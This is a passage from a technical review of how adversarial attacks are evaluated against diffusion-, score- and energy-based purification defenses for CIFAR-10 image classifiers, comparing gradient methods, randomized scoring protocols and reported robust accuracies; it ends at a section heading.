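One mismatch between the forward and backward passes was a rounding error in time. A common software library for stochastic differential equations stores the current time in one number format, while the checkpointing code may update it in another. The small differences accumulate, so the backward pass evaluates the diffusion network at slightly different times from the forward pass. A subtler mismatch occurs when GPU software uses a different routine to recompute a step. In one DiffPure test, this caused a relative gradient error of about 7 × 10⁻⁵, which disappeared when the researchers made the software use the same routine both times. An error that small can flip the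 signs only of gradient entries very close to zero.

Gradients computed for guided purifiers had a more serious omission. In GDMP, the attacked image affects the result both as the chain's starting point and through the guidance at every later step. The full gradient sums all these contributions, but ordinary checkpointing code includes only the path through the chain. The guidance is itself a gradient, so differentiating it also requires second derivatives, which the software drops by default.

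Leaving out part of the gradient made MimicDiffusion look far more robust than it was. This purifier starts from pure noise and uses the attacked image only as guidance, so an attacker who omits the guidance path gets no useful gradient. Its designers reported 92.67% robust accuracy, but Kassis and colleagues restored the missing path and measured 25.78% under a majority vote.

Kassis and colleagues found another error in the code for *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024), an attack that concentrates on the purifications it identifies as vulnerable instead of averaging over all of them. The code ran the purifier forward in fine steps but backpropagated as if the steps were coarse, so it computed gradients for a different chain. Wang and colleagues had reported a robust accuracy of 36.91% for DiffPure under their full-gradient baseline, counting an image as broken if any of ten purifications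 failed. Kassis and colleagues obtained 17.19% by the same count, and DiffHammer with correct gradients lowered this to 10.16%. Under a majority vote over the ten purifications, however, DiffHammer beat the baseline by only three images out of 256 against DiffPure and did clearly worse than the baseline against GDMP.

Attacks can be weak even when their gradients are correct. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used checkpointing to compute exact gradients through DiffPure. Kassis and colleagues cite its result as 62.11% robust accuracy and report 48.05% with their own code, but they also changed the attack algorithm, so corrected gradients may not explain the whole drop. Li and colleagues reached 45.83% with their own checkpointed attack and more computation. They blame the weakness of an earlier checkpointed attack, which left 53.52%, on too few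 PGD steps or random runs. Doubling the random runs in their own attack gave 45.64%, and doubling the steps gave 46.16%, so it had levelled off. For plain DiffPure, too little computation seems to weaken attacks about as much as programming faults do, but for guided purifiers, no amount of computation can make up for a missing gradient path.

### Whether extra steps add robustness

With full gradients available, Li and colleagues could test whether a longer denoising chain protects the classifier or only obstructs the attacker. They kept the initial noise fixed and removed it with a sampler that adds no further noise. Robust accuracy was 41.21% with 100 denoising steps and 41.41% with one step, while natural accuracy was 93.50% and 91.80%, respectively. The 99 extra steps made the attack much slower but did not make the defense more robust.

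With five denoising steps, raising the initial noise level from 100 to 150 on the model's scale of 1,000 increased robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02% but lowered natural accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89%.

A Langevin chain offers no such clean test, because each step both adds noise and lengthens the computation that the attacker has to differentiate.

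## Deciding when a randomized classifier has been fooled

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy only if every recorded attack success is genuine. With a deterministic classifier, one wrong label is enough to show that the attack succeeded. A random purifier can produce a wrong label by chance, and frequent checks during an attack make this more likely to happen at least once. Suppose a defended classifier mislabels an image in 10% of single runs, and the attacker checks once after each of 50 steps. Even if the attack has no effect, the chance of at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. An evaluator who stops at the first error would almost always count the image as broken, although the prediction averaged over many runs is correct. With an error rate of 1% per run, a false success would still occur about 40% of the time.

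### Screening with 15 chains and confirming with 150

Before 2021, evaluators usually scored randomized defenses with a single run or with the 10 to 30 runs that the attack used for its gradient. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu considered this unsound. They defined the defended classifier as the average F(x), so an image counts as adversarial only if F itself gives the wrong label. In their experiments, many images changed label between estimates of F that used about 10 chains, but kept the correct label when the estimates used about 150.

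The attack in *Stochastic Security* first checks the classifier's label using the 15 chains that supply its gradients. If the label is wrong, it checks again with 150 new chains. The paper describes using different numbers of chains as a compromise made only to save computation. Ideally, the attacker and the defender would use the same number.

A borderline image shows why the confirmation needs so many. Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by 0.3 on average, and the lead varies between chains with a Gaussian standard deviation of 1. The correct label is then the right answer for F, and every wrong label is a false success. If the attack leaves this lead unchanged, the error rates are:

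| Chains averaged per check | Wrong label in one check | At least one wrong label in 50 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | almost 100% |
| 15 | 12% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 1.7% | 57% |
| 150 | 0.012% | 0.6% |

Counting the classifier as fooled only if it fails both the screen and the confirmation lowers the last figure to about 0.07%. The screen rarely favors the defense by missing a successful attack. If the average lead were −0.3, meaning the attack had succeeded, 15 chains would detect this 88% of the time, and a success missed at one step could still be detected at the next.

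No fixed number of chains is enough for every image. With an average lead of 0.1, even 150 chains give the wrong label about 11% of the time, and a false success becomes likely over 50 steps. The protocol counts any confirmed success as final, so its remaining errors favour the attacker and accumulate as the attack continues. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu found that 150 chains gave stable results over several hundred attack steps, though they expected more chains to raise the measured robustness slightly.

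### Re-scoring saved images

Du and colleagues score the attack separately, after it has finished and saved its adversarial images. A second program purifies each saved image with H_def = 50 new chains, averages the logits and records the label.

The new chains played no part in choosing the image, so a chance misclassification during the attack no longer counts. Scoring only once also means that 50 chains are enough for images that would need more under repeated checks. In the example above, one check with 50 chains is wrong 1.7% of the time, while the chance of at least one error in 50 such checks is 57%. A single final check can err in either direction, because an image that does fool the classifier can still receive the correct label by chance.

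An evaluator can change the number of defense replicates without repeating the attack. For the energy-based defense, re-scoring took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for a full evaluation.

To measure how much the result varies, Du and colleagues ran three trials of a full-gradient attack on DiffPure with the same 60 images.

| Defense replicates | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Mean robust accuracy | Standard deviation |
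|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.33% | 56.67% | 58.33% | 54.44% | 5.36 |
| 30 | 55.00% | 58.33% | 60.00% | 57.78% | 2.55 |
| 50 | 55.00% | 56.67% | 58.33% | 56.67% | 1.67 |

With one chain per image, the trials differed by as many as six images, and with 50 chains they differed by at most two. A smaller spread with more chains agrees with theory, but three trials are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If the true spread were the same with 1 and 50 chains, and the results were independent and Gaussian, chance would produce a ratio this large between the standard deviations about 9% of the time.

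These standard deviations also leave out the effect of sampling only 60 images, which adds a standard error of about 6.4 points to the accuracy. DiffPure's accuracy under the same kind of attack was 41.76% on 510 images, about 15 points below the mean here. The small trials are therefore useful for estimating the spread between runs, but they are weak evidence of how robust DiffPure is.

### Why 50 chains

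Two further checks provide most of the support for using 50 chains per estimate. Du and colleagues plotted the scores of the correct class and the strongest wrong class for one adversarial image, using 1, 20 and 50 chains. They judged 50 sufficient when the two sets of scores were well separated.

Du and colleagues also scored each adversarial image ten times with 1, 20, 50 and 100 chains, and tested whether the scores of the two classes differed. The share of images with a p-value below 0.0001 rose with the number of chains. This supports using more than one chain, but not 50 in particular. With enough chains, any image with a real difference between the two scores will pass such a test, even if its label would still change occasionally. They call 50 a practical compromise between stability and computation on CIFAR-10, and leave the right number for other settings to future work.

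Averaging over more chains strengthens whichever label is already ahead, so it usually raises accuracy against a weak attack and can lower it against a strong one. DiffPure's robust accuracy against the identity attack rose from 80.39% with one chain to 86.08% with 50, but against the full-gradient attack it fell from 43.53% to 41.76%. The discrete-time diffusion purifier's accuracy rose from 70.98% to 76.47% under the identity attack and fell from 41.56% to 35.48% under the full-gradient attack. Scoring with a single chain therefore overstated the strength of the identity attack and understated that of the full-gradient attack.

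### Which image to keep

An attack with 100 steps produces 100 candidate images, and the evaluator has to decide which one to re-score.

Keeping the first misclassified image is a poor choice when the attack uses few chains. The first error often comes from an unlucky draw on a borderline image, and the attack then stops before it has moved the average prediction far enough. For one image, Du and colleagues show that the loss levelled off after about 20 steps and was much lower at the first error than later in the attack. An image saved that early is more likely to be classified correctly when the evaluator re-scores it.

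Kang and colleagues addressed part of this problem in DiffAttack by treating each classification as a weighted coin toss. A single error therefore does not show that the classifier usually mislabels the image. Their attack keeps changing an image after the classifier has mislabeled it, to make errors more likely on later runs.

The last image reflects every step of the attack, and its selection doesn't depend on luck. But PGD with a fixed step size can move away from a better earlier image. Choosing the image with the highest estimated loss avoids this, but the choice then depends partly on luck, because each estimate averages only 20 chains. If 100 images were equally good and their loss estimates had independent Gaussian errors, the highest estimate would exceed the true loss by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. The evaluator should therefore not use that estimate as evidence of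 success. Scoring the chosen image again with new chains corrects the estimate, but it can't recover a better image that the attack discarded.

Du and colleagues kept the last image from PGD and the highest-loss misclassified image from APGD. Robust accuracy was similar under the two attacks, at 41.76% with PGD and 42.75% with APGD for DiffPure, and 35.48% and 35.29% for the discrete-time purifier. This is mildly reassuring, but the attacks also choose their step sizes differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of which image is kept.

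A randomized defense can look stronger than it is if the attack uses a bad rule for deciding which images to save. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, by Yiming Liu and colleagues, describes this fault in the version of AutoAttack meant for random defenses, which accepted an image as adversarial after one wrong label. It could even save the original photograph if the purifier happened to fail on it. Such an image usually gets the correct label on the next run, so the evaluation counts the defense as having survived an attack that stopped too early.

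Liu and colleagues changed the software to evaluate each candidate 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy.

| Purifier | Original AutoAttack | Corrected AutoAttack | PGD, 20 steps with 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 62.11% | 56.25% | 55.96% |
| DDPM (random denoising) | 57.81% | 46.88% | 48.63% |
| DDIM (denoising without added noise) | 50.20% | 40.62% | 44.73% |

The correction lowered robust accuracy by 6 to 11 points. It may also explain part of an earlier result by Lee and Kim, who measured DiffPure's robust accuracy as 63.60% with AutoAttack and 46.84% with PGD and averaging, and recommended the latter.

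### Re-scoring DiffAttack

Du and colleagues applied their scoring program to adversarial images from DiffAttack, and its success rate dropped sharply.

| Purifier | DiffAttack, as published | DiffAttack, one new run | DiffAttack, 50 new runs | Full-gradient attack, 50 new runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 46.88% | 55.49% | 61.57% | 42.75% |
| Discrete-time purifier | 54.69% | 64.70% | 67.65% | 35.29% |

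For DiffPure, a single new run accounts for 8.6 points of the difference, and averaging over 50 runs adds another 6.1. For the discrete-time purifier, the corresponding figures are about 10 and 3 points. Du and colleagues attribute such gaps to reporting success during the attack, based on the first image that happens to be misclassified. The large change after one new run fits this explanation, because an image selected on an unlucky draw would often be classified correctly on the next.

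Other differences between the experiments may contribute. The evaluations may have used different images. Du and colleagues list DiffAttack's natural accuracy as 87.50% for DiffPure and 100% for the discrete-time purifier, while the DiffAttack paper gives 89.02% and 87.50%. DiffAttack also keeps changing images after they are misclassified, and it is unclear how this fits with scoring the first failure.

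If the re-scored figures are right, the published ones counted some false successes, so they understated both purifiers' robustness to DiffAttack and were not valid upper bounds on the robust accuracy of the averaged classifier. But 61.57% is also a poor estimate of DiffPure's robustness. It measures DiffPure's accuracy on one set of images, made with gradients that Du and colleagues consider approximate, and their own attack caused errors on many more images under the same scoring rule.

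### One query with unknown randomness

The averaged classifier is only one possible target. Diffusion purifiers usually run once per image, as Liu and colleagues point out, and return the resulting label. If an attacker can submit an image only once and cannot predict the noise, the relevant quantity is the probability p that a single run gives the correct label. Robust accuracy is then the average of p over the attacked images.

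Lee and Kim repeated their evaluation five times and reported the mean and standard deviation of the accuracy, such as 46.84% ± 1.44 for DiffPure. Averaging accuracies differs from averaging scores before choosing a label. If a single run has a 90% chance of labeling an image correctly, that image contributes 0.9 on average when accuracies are averaged, but it normally counts as fully correct when scores are averaged first.

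A single-run figure should also come from new runs on the saved image. Otherwise, the evaluator reports a single-run result after giving the attacker 50 or 100 chances.

### Unlimited retries

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly until the classifier mislabels it. This attacker needs no gradients and sees only the returned label. The threat is realistic when queries are easy to make, failures carry no penalty and one success is valuable.

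If the classifier returns the correct label with probability p on each independent run, the defense survives N attempts with probability pᴺ. At p = 0.9, it survives 50 attempts about 0.5% of the time. The 99.5% given as a false-success rate at the start of this section is therefore the actual success rate for an attacker who has 50 attempts and needs only one to succeed.

Lucas and colleagues compare this with a defense that resets its random seed before every prediction. The same image then always gets the same label, so resubmitting it doesn't help an attacker. Averaged over images and seeds, both versions are equally accurate on the first attempt. With more attempts, the random version can only do worse, since pᴺ is smaller than p whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1. This holds on average but not for every image, because a fixed seed may misclassify a particular image and will then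 do so every time.

An experiment on randomized smoothing tested the argument by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouping the results into votes of different sizes. The random version became less accurate than the fixed-seed version as attempts accumulated, even with the 100 copies per vote used in the original smoothing experiment.

Averaging more chains slows this attacker considerably. For the borderline image with an average lead of 0.3, the attacker would need about 59 attempts on average against 50 chains, and about 8,400 against 150. Scoring rules used in research can closely match this threat. One is the any-of-ten count that Kassis and colleagues applied to DiffPure, which gave less than half the robust accuracy of their majority vote.

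Fixing the seed may protect a Langevin defense less than a simpler one. The attacker can make a tiny change to one pixel before each retry. If the chain magnifies small differences, as the 2021 defense's slightly positive Lyapunov exponent suggests, each altered copy could behave somewhat like a new random draw.

### An attacker who knows the seed

A fixed seed is also risky, because an attacker who learns it can reproduce the defender's noise exactly and attack a deterministic system. Liu and colleagues tested this with a DDPM purifier, which adds noise to the image in a forward process and again in the reverse process that denoises it. They computed exact gradients and varied how much of the noise the attacker knew.

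| Noise known to the attacker | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Forward process only | 45.41% |
| Reverse process only | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

They conclude that diffusion purifiers owe most of their robustness to hiding the most effective direction of attack, and remove adversarial perturbations poorly.

Lucas and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about randomness. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 88% when it was random and 67% with a fixed seed, and they inferred that most of its robustness came from deterministic denoising. Switching between just two noise patterns raised robust accuracy to 83%. The fixed and random versions of JEM, an energy-based model, were almost equally robust with one, two or five chains.

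The attack probably explains much of the disagreement. Lucas and colleagues ran AutoAttack's version of APGD on the published DiffPure code. Their attack left 88% accuracy, so it was far too weak to show how much vulnerability the noise hid. They also describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component and reset the seed only for that noise. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, knowing only the forward noise made a difference of less than two points. The JEM result is hard to apply to a long Langevin chain because JEM's samplers did little to protect it.

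Both experiments with diffusion models concern defenders who purify an image once. Knowing the seed should help an attacker less when the defender averages many chains, because a perturbation then has to work against all of them together. Liu and colleagues tested a related case in which the attacker knew 128 possible sets of noise and followed the average gradient over them. On 128 images, this raised the loss much less than an attack on one known set. They used a single gradient step scaled to different lengths, so an attack with more steps might have done better. Lucas and colleagues found that random and fixed-seed smoothing were equally robust to PGD once the vote included about five noisy copies. Knowing all the seeds of a 150-chain Langevin defense would therefore probably help an attacker little, except by keeping the target the same from step to step.

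Hoang and colleagues designed PurSAMERE to be deterministic so that, once its seeds are fixed and known, the same image always gets the same label and one wrong label is conclusive. They compare its 69.08% robust accuracy with four known-seed results from Liu and colleagues, which range from 4.98% to 39.16%, and present all five as results of the same 20-step BPDA attack. However, Liu and colleagues differentiated through their purifiers exactly, while Hoang and colleagues treated their own purifier as the identity when computing gradients, which made PurSAMERE's test much easier. Knowing the seed removes the error due to randomness, but a wrong gradient can still make the attack weak.

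Fixing the seed lets evaluators look for such errors without gradients. Lucas and colleagues propose picking a few random directions around an image and testing every point on the grid they span. With two directions and 51 positions along each, this takes 2,601 classifications. They tried such searches on a classifier whose discontinuous activation function was already known to make gradients misleading. The grid searches found 95% of the images that any method had shown to be vulnerable, while one run of PGD limited to the same directions found 63%. On an undefended classifier, one run of PGD found 92%. A grid covers only a tiny part of the 3,072-dimensional space, so a search that finds no errors is weak evidence of robustness. Finding errors that PGD misses is still a clear warning that the gradients may be misleading.

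### What averaging costs the defender

A robustness figure for the averaged classifier applies only if the defender runs enough chains for each prediction. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu report that 1,500 Langevin steps on a batch of 100 images take about 13 seconds on a consumer graphics card. At that rate, a prediction takes about 20 seconds with 150 chains and about 6.5 seconds with 50. Classifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images once with 150 chains would take one card more than two days.

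This timing is for a very small energy network, with fewer than 700,000 parameters. Sampling from the larger IGEBM and JEM networks is 20 to 30 times slower, so a 150-chain prediction with either would take roughly seven to ten minutes.

The chains are independent, so a defender can spread them over several graphics cards and shorten the wait, though the total computation stays the same. A defender could also save work by stopping early on easy images. An image that a single run mislabels 10% of the time needs only about 15 chains for a very reliable answer, if its leads are roughly Gaussian. Borderline images need the most chains, and an attacker will try to produce such images.

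## The score-based purifier ADP under full-gradient attack

When purification takes only a few steps, an attacker can compute its full gradient with ordinary software and no checkpointing. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) designed such a purifier, Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*. ADP takes about ten steps, because they considered chains of more than 1,000 too slow for practical use. They reported 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, but two other groups later measured about 33%.

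### Ten steps instead of 1,500

The network in a Langevin defense learns an energy, and the purifier then uses the energy's gradient. Yoon and colleagues point out that a fairly accurate energy can still have an inaccurate gradient. Their network s(x) learns the direction of movement itself, through denoising score matching. In training, they add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to a photograph x to get a noisy copy x̃, then adjust the network to minimize

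E ‖ x̃ + σ² s(x̃) − x ‖²

The network learns which way to move a noisy image to recover the original. Its ideal output is the score, which diffusion purifiers also use in place of −∇U. Training covers 232 noise levels, from barely visible to strong enough to hide the image.

To purify an image x, ADP adds noise once and then follows the network without adding any more:

x₀ = x + 0.25 z

x_t = x_{t−1} + γ_t s(x_{t−1}), for t = 1, …, 10

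The defense chooses each step size γ_t by making a tiny trial move and measuring how much the score changes. It repeats the procedure ten times with fresh noise z and averages the class probabilities, whereas the Langevin defense averages logits. One prediction takes about 200 passes through the score network, half of them for the trial moves. The 2021 Langevin defense needed 225,000 gradient evaluations, though of a much smaller network.

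The noise of 0.25 is about eight times the attacker's limit for each pixel value. Yoon and colleagues argue that it therefore screens out the perturbation and also makes the image resemble the network's training data. The first argument has the same weakness here as for the Langevin chain. A perturbation that uses the full limit everywhere still stands out from the noise by about seven standard deviations, so the score network has to remove what the noise doesn't screen out.

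ADP is far easier to differentiate than the long chain. Once z is fixed, the remaining steps are deterministic. If the step sizes are treated as constants, the derivative of the purifier is a product of ten matrices of the form I + γ_t ∇s(x_{t−1}). Computing it requires only first derivatives of the network, as with diffusion purifiers.

### The original evaluation

Yoon and colleagues worried that repeated passes through a network might obscure the gradient, so they relied mainly on BPDA, treating the purifier as the identity in the backward pass. They averaged over 15 random runs at each attack step. They also tried two "joint" attacks, which combine the classifier's gradient with the direction in which the purifier moves the image. One uses the score, on the reasoning that the purifier will barely change an image whose score is small.

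The last attack by Yoon and colleagues, SPSA, uses no derivatives. It adds a random pattern of small changes to one copy of the image, subtracts the same pattern from another, runs both copies through the whole defense and compares the losses. With enough patterns, the differences give an estimate of the full procedure's gradient. Yoon and colleagues used 1,280 samples per estimate.

| Attack | ADP | ADP without added noise |
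|---|---|---|
| None | 86.14% | 90.60% |
| PGD on the classifier alone | 80.24% | not given |
| BPDA, 40 steps | 70.01% | 76.87% |
| BPDA, 100 steps | 69.71% | not given |
| Joint attack with the score | 70.61% | 80.81% |
| Joint attack with the full purifier | 78.39% | 80.58% |
| SPSA | 80.80% | 47.6% |

BPDA with averaging was the strongest attack on the complete defense, which matched general opinion. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced DiffPure, describes it as the default attack on the best purifiers of the time. ADP scored 69.71% under this attack, ahead of every adversarially trained classifier in the comparison, the best of which scored 64.08%.

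Without the added noise, SPSA beat BPDA by 29 points. An attack that doesn't use derivatives should not beat one that does, so this was strong evidence that the identity was a poor approximation of the gradient of ADP's purifier. Yoon and colleagues acknowledged that the noiseless version was vulnerable to an attack that estimates the gradient of the full procedure, and presented the added noise as the remedy.

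But SPSA's failure against the complete defense is weak evidence that the noise fixed the problem. SPSA did slightly worse than PGD that ignored the purifier, so it found almost nothing useful. If the two copies of an image receive different noise, the difference in their losses is mostly random, and 1,280 samples may be too few to average that out. The paper lists a full-gradient attack and gives its formula, but reports no CIFAR-10 figure for it.

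Two appendix experiments gave further reason for caution. ADP's robust accuracy under BPDA was still falling as the attacker averaged more runs, from 70.01% with 15 runs to 67.60% with 50. It was also only 6.08% with a noise level of 0.05, compared with 76.87% without noise. The noiseless version used a hand-tuned schedule of step sizes, so the two are not strictly comparable, but a purifier that really removed perturbations would probably not lose 70 points from a little noise.

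Yoon and colleagues also offered a guarantee that doesn't depend on any attack. Because ADP adds Gaussian noise before a deterministic computation, they could treat it as randomized smoothing, for which theory gives a radius within which no perturbation changes the averaged label:

R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Here σ is the added noise, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most likely labels, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function. The certification used 100 noisy copies per image. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is only about 0.38 at 99.9% confidence, even if all 100 copies get the same label. The ℓ∞ attacks can make perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 1.7, so the guarantee is irrelevant to the 69.71% figure.

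### Differentiating through the purifier

Croce and colleagues observed that attacking ADP doesn't require BPDA, since the defense consists only of passes through two differentiable networks. They took gradients through the purification and ran ten steps of APGD, averaging over 200 random runs at each step. Robust accuracy on 1,000 images fell to 33.7%, while natural accuracy on the same images was 86.9%. They scored the finished images five times with new noise, and the results had a standard deviation of 0.54 points.

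Their gradient was not quite complete, because they treated the step sizes as constants. Including the step-size calculation did not improve the attack.

Lee and Kim confirmed the result with different attack settings. They describe ADP as taking up to eight purification steps, few enough for ordinary backpropagation. Their attack used 200 PGD steps, with 20 random runs per step, on 512 images. They also ran BPDA and AutoAttack on ADP, so comparing their figures separates the effect of the gradient from other differences between the evaluations.

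| Attack on ADP | Attack steps | Runs per step | Evaluation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 100 | 15 | Yoon and colleagues | 69.71% |
| BPDA | 100 | 20 | Lee and Kim | 66.91% |
| AutoAttack, random version | 100 | 20 | Lee and Kim | 59.53% |
| PGD, full gradient | 200 | 20 | Lee and Kim | 33.48% |
| APGD, full gradient | 10 | 200 | Croce and colleagues | 33.7% |

Lee and Kim's BPDA result is close to the original one, so the original evaluators seem to have run their attack correctly. PGD with the full gradient lowered accuracy by another 33 points. It used twice as many steps as BPDA in these tests, but when Yoon and colleagues increased BPDA from 40 to 100 steps, accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, so the number of steps can't account for much of the gap.

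The two full-gradient attacks gave nearly identical results partly by luck, because testing 512 or 1,000 images gives a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points. The agreement still suggests that neither evaluation used far too few attack steps or random runs, though a stronger attack may exist. Du and colleagues did not include ADP in their 2026 tests.

ADP provides some protection against these attacks, raising the underlying classifier's robust accuracy from 0% to about a third. However, Croce and colleagues found that it makes inference take 176 times as long. Adversarial training offers a much better tradeoff between robustness and inference time. In Lee and Kim's comparison, an adversarially trained network of the same architecture had 87.51% natural accuracy and 63.38% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and it needed only one pass per image.

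### Why AutoAttack did worse than plain PGD

ADP's robust accuracy was 26 points higher under AutoAttack than under plain PGD, although Lee and Kim gave both attacks gradients through the whole purifier. The standard version of AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn: two forms of APGD, a search for the smallest successful perturbation, and a black-box attack called Square. The random version uses only APGD, with two different losses, and averages gradients over random runs.

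Part of the problem is how AutoAttack chooses which images to save. Besides accepting an image after a single chance error, it returns the original photograph when it finds no wrong label, discarding an altered image that may have been very close to misclassification. Croce and colleagues measured the effect of discarding such images on another purifier, which starts from a random point. Robust accuracy was 69.2% with APGD's default rule and 65.9% when they saved the images with the highest loss.

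The noise may also disrupt APGD's automatic step size, as Li and colleagues suggest. The algorithm halves its step when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, and then returns to the best image so far. If each step truly raises the loss by 0.02 and an estimate from 20 runs has a standard deviation of 0.06, the estimated loss will rise on only 59% of steps, so APGD will shorten its steps even though the attack is going well. With 200 runs per estimate, the estimated loss will rise on 77% of steps, just enough to keep the step size. This may be why APGD worked for Croce and colleagues.

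It is unclear how much each problem matters. The corrected acceptance rule in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* brought AutoAttack roughly level with PGD, which suggests that the saved images are the main cause. But Liu and colleagues did not test the correction on ADP, and in the cases they did test, it changed the results by at most 11 points, much less than the gap for ADP.

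The search itself can also be weak. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* compares AutoAttack with plain PGD with averaging on a defense that applies random image transformations. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack left 61.13% accuracy and PGD left 33.83%. On a set of larger photographs, the researchers counted an image as broken if AutoAttack had fooled the classifier even once. Even with this generous count, AutoAttack left 77.34% accuracy, compared with 70.79% for PGD under ordinary scoring, so discarded successes cannot explain AutoAttack's weaker result.

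Plain PGD uses a fixed step size and continues after a chance misclassification, so errors in individual gradients can cancel out over many steps. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), 500 steps of plain PGD, without averaging gradients at each step, were more effective than AutoAttack against a later randomized defense. The researchers attribute this to the large number of steps.

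Evaluators can't fix the problem just by choosing the version of AutoAttack made for random defenses. The DiffPure paper found that the standard version was sometimes stronger, so it used both and reported the lower accuracy. Lee and Kim prefer PGD with averaging for diffusion-based purifiers, in which they include ADP.

### Testing defenses that compute at test time

ADP was one of nine defenses in the study by Croce and colleagues, all of which run an optimization or other iterative computation on each image before or during classification. The designers had overstated the robustness of all nine, and for four of them the new attacks cut the reported figure by more than half. Five of the defenses were applied to classifiers that were already robust. Four of these made the classifier less robust, and the fifth did not improve it. Although ADP was also less robust than reported, it added far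 more robustness to its classifier than any of the other eight defenses did.

No single attack was best against every defense. Croce and colleagues therefore recommend a series of tests:

1. Attack the classifier without its defense, and other available models too, then run the resulting images through the defense. Keep images that raised the loss even if they did not change the label.
2. Run black-box attacks, which need only scores or labels, to check that the defense makes the classifier more robust at all.
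3. Attack the full defense with its own gradients where possible, using APGD with several losses and restarts.
4. If those gradients fail, use BPDA and try several stand-ins, including gradients from images along the purification path.
5. If the defense is random, average over runs or fix the random seed at each attack step.
6. Build an attack for the particular defense, and check that it beats attacks that ignore the defense.

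One defense, which makes the classifier more confident in its first guess, had a reported robust accuracy of 79.2%. A black-box attack that saw only the predicted labels reduced this to 66.6%, the same accuracy it left the classifier with when the defense was removed. The defense had flattened the scores that other attacks rely on without changing the labels.

ADP's original evaluation already covered much of the list. It included a transfer attack and a black-box attack, averaged over random runs, and adaptive attacks, the best of which beat the transfer attack by ten points. The important omission was the third test, which needed no special method and only moderate memory for a purifier of ten steps.

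## The long-run energy-based defense under full-gradient attack

In May 2026, Yuan Du, Mitch Hill and HanQin Cai published a full-gradient attack on a retrained, smooth version of the long-run defense. *Stochastic Security* had reported 54.90% robust accuracy for the original defense under BPDA in 2021. Hill was the first author of that paper, and Hill and Du had both worked on its 2022 successor, *EBM Life Cycle*. Du had already used the attack against diffusion- and energy-based purifiers in a 2025 dissertation, *Robust Evaluation Framework On Adversarial Purification*, whose committee Cai chaired.

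### The attack and its result

A full-gradient attack on the 2021 network would have gained nothing over BPDA, because with leaky ReLU units the exact derivative of the Langevin chain is the identity matrix. Du and colleagues therefore trained a new energy network with the same structure but a smooth activation function. They kept the rest of the defense, which runs 1,500 Langevin steps and then applies an ordinary classifier.

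The evaluation used 510 randomly drawn CIFAR-10 images, the same ones used in every CIFAR-10 experiment of this size. The attack took 100 PGD steps of 2/255 on each image, averaged over 20 chains at every step, and used checkpointing to differentiate through all of them. The final image was then scored with 50 new chains. Each image took about 13 minutes, and the experiment took four and a half days. At that speed, the full test set of 10,000 images would take about three months.

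| Attack on the smooth defense | Limit | Accuracy, one chain | Accuracy, 50 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 75.88% | 84.51% |
| BPDA+EOT | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.14% | 49.80% |
| Full gradient | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8.43% | 6.08% |
| BPDA+EOT | ℓ2, 0.5 | 63.33% | 73.13% |
| Full gradient | ℓ2, 0.5 | 41.96% | 41.76% |

A robust accuracy of 6.08% means that the defense labeled 31 of the 510 images correctly under attack. Without an attack, it labeled 431 correctly, so the attack succeeded on about 93% of those, compared with about 35% for the 2021 attack. A 95% confidence interval for the robust accuracy runs from about 4.3% to 8.5%. This interval accounts only for the random choice of images, and a stronger attack could still lower the figure.

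A classifier that always answered "cat" would be about 10% accurate, so the attacked defense does worse than guessing. The attack steers images toward wrong classes, whereas merely disrupting the chain would make the labels close to random. The steering is reliable enough that averaging 50 chains makes the defense slightly worse, even though the attacker didn't know the noise in those chains.

This settles, for the smooth network, whether a change of 8/255 is enough to defeat a long chain, but it is less clear how the change does so. The perturbation may push the image into the basin of another class, so that a ship slowly turns into a truck. Or the purified image may still look like a ship but contain details that cause the classifier to mislabel it. Accuracy figures can't distinguish these two explanations, but showing purified images to people would help.

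Du and colleagues repeated the attack with APGD, and robust accuracy was again 6.08%. If the model classified different images correctly under each attack, counting only those it classified correctly under both would give a lower figure.

The ℓ2 attack cut accuracy by half, even though it limits the total length of the perturbation to 0.5, less than a third of the 1.7 that the ℓ∞ attack can reach. In 2021, the Langevin defense had compared most favorably with adversarial training under ℓ2 attacks, but those tests also relied on BPDA. For the smooth network, BPDA overstated ℓ2 robustness by 31 points.

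The ℓ2 figure of 41.76% may itself be a loose bound. Du and colleagues give a PGD step size of 2/255 and no separate value for ℓ2, and neither way of interpreting that number suits a careful search. If 2/255 is the length of each step, the attack needs 64 of its 100 steps to reach the limit. If it is the change to every pixel value, one step has a length of 0.43, which is most of the permitted distance.

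The two diffusion purifiers in the same study did better, with 35% to 42% accuracy under the full-gradient ℓ∞ attack. BPDA had overstated the accuracy of all three defenses by 41 to 44 points, but the energy-based defense had the lowest accuracy under BPDA, so little accuracy remained. Its network is also far smaller, which may partly explain the result.

### How much of the drop comes from the gradient

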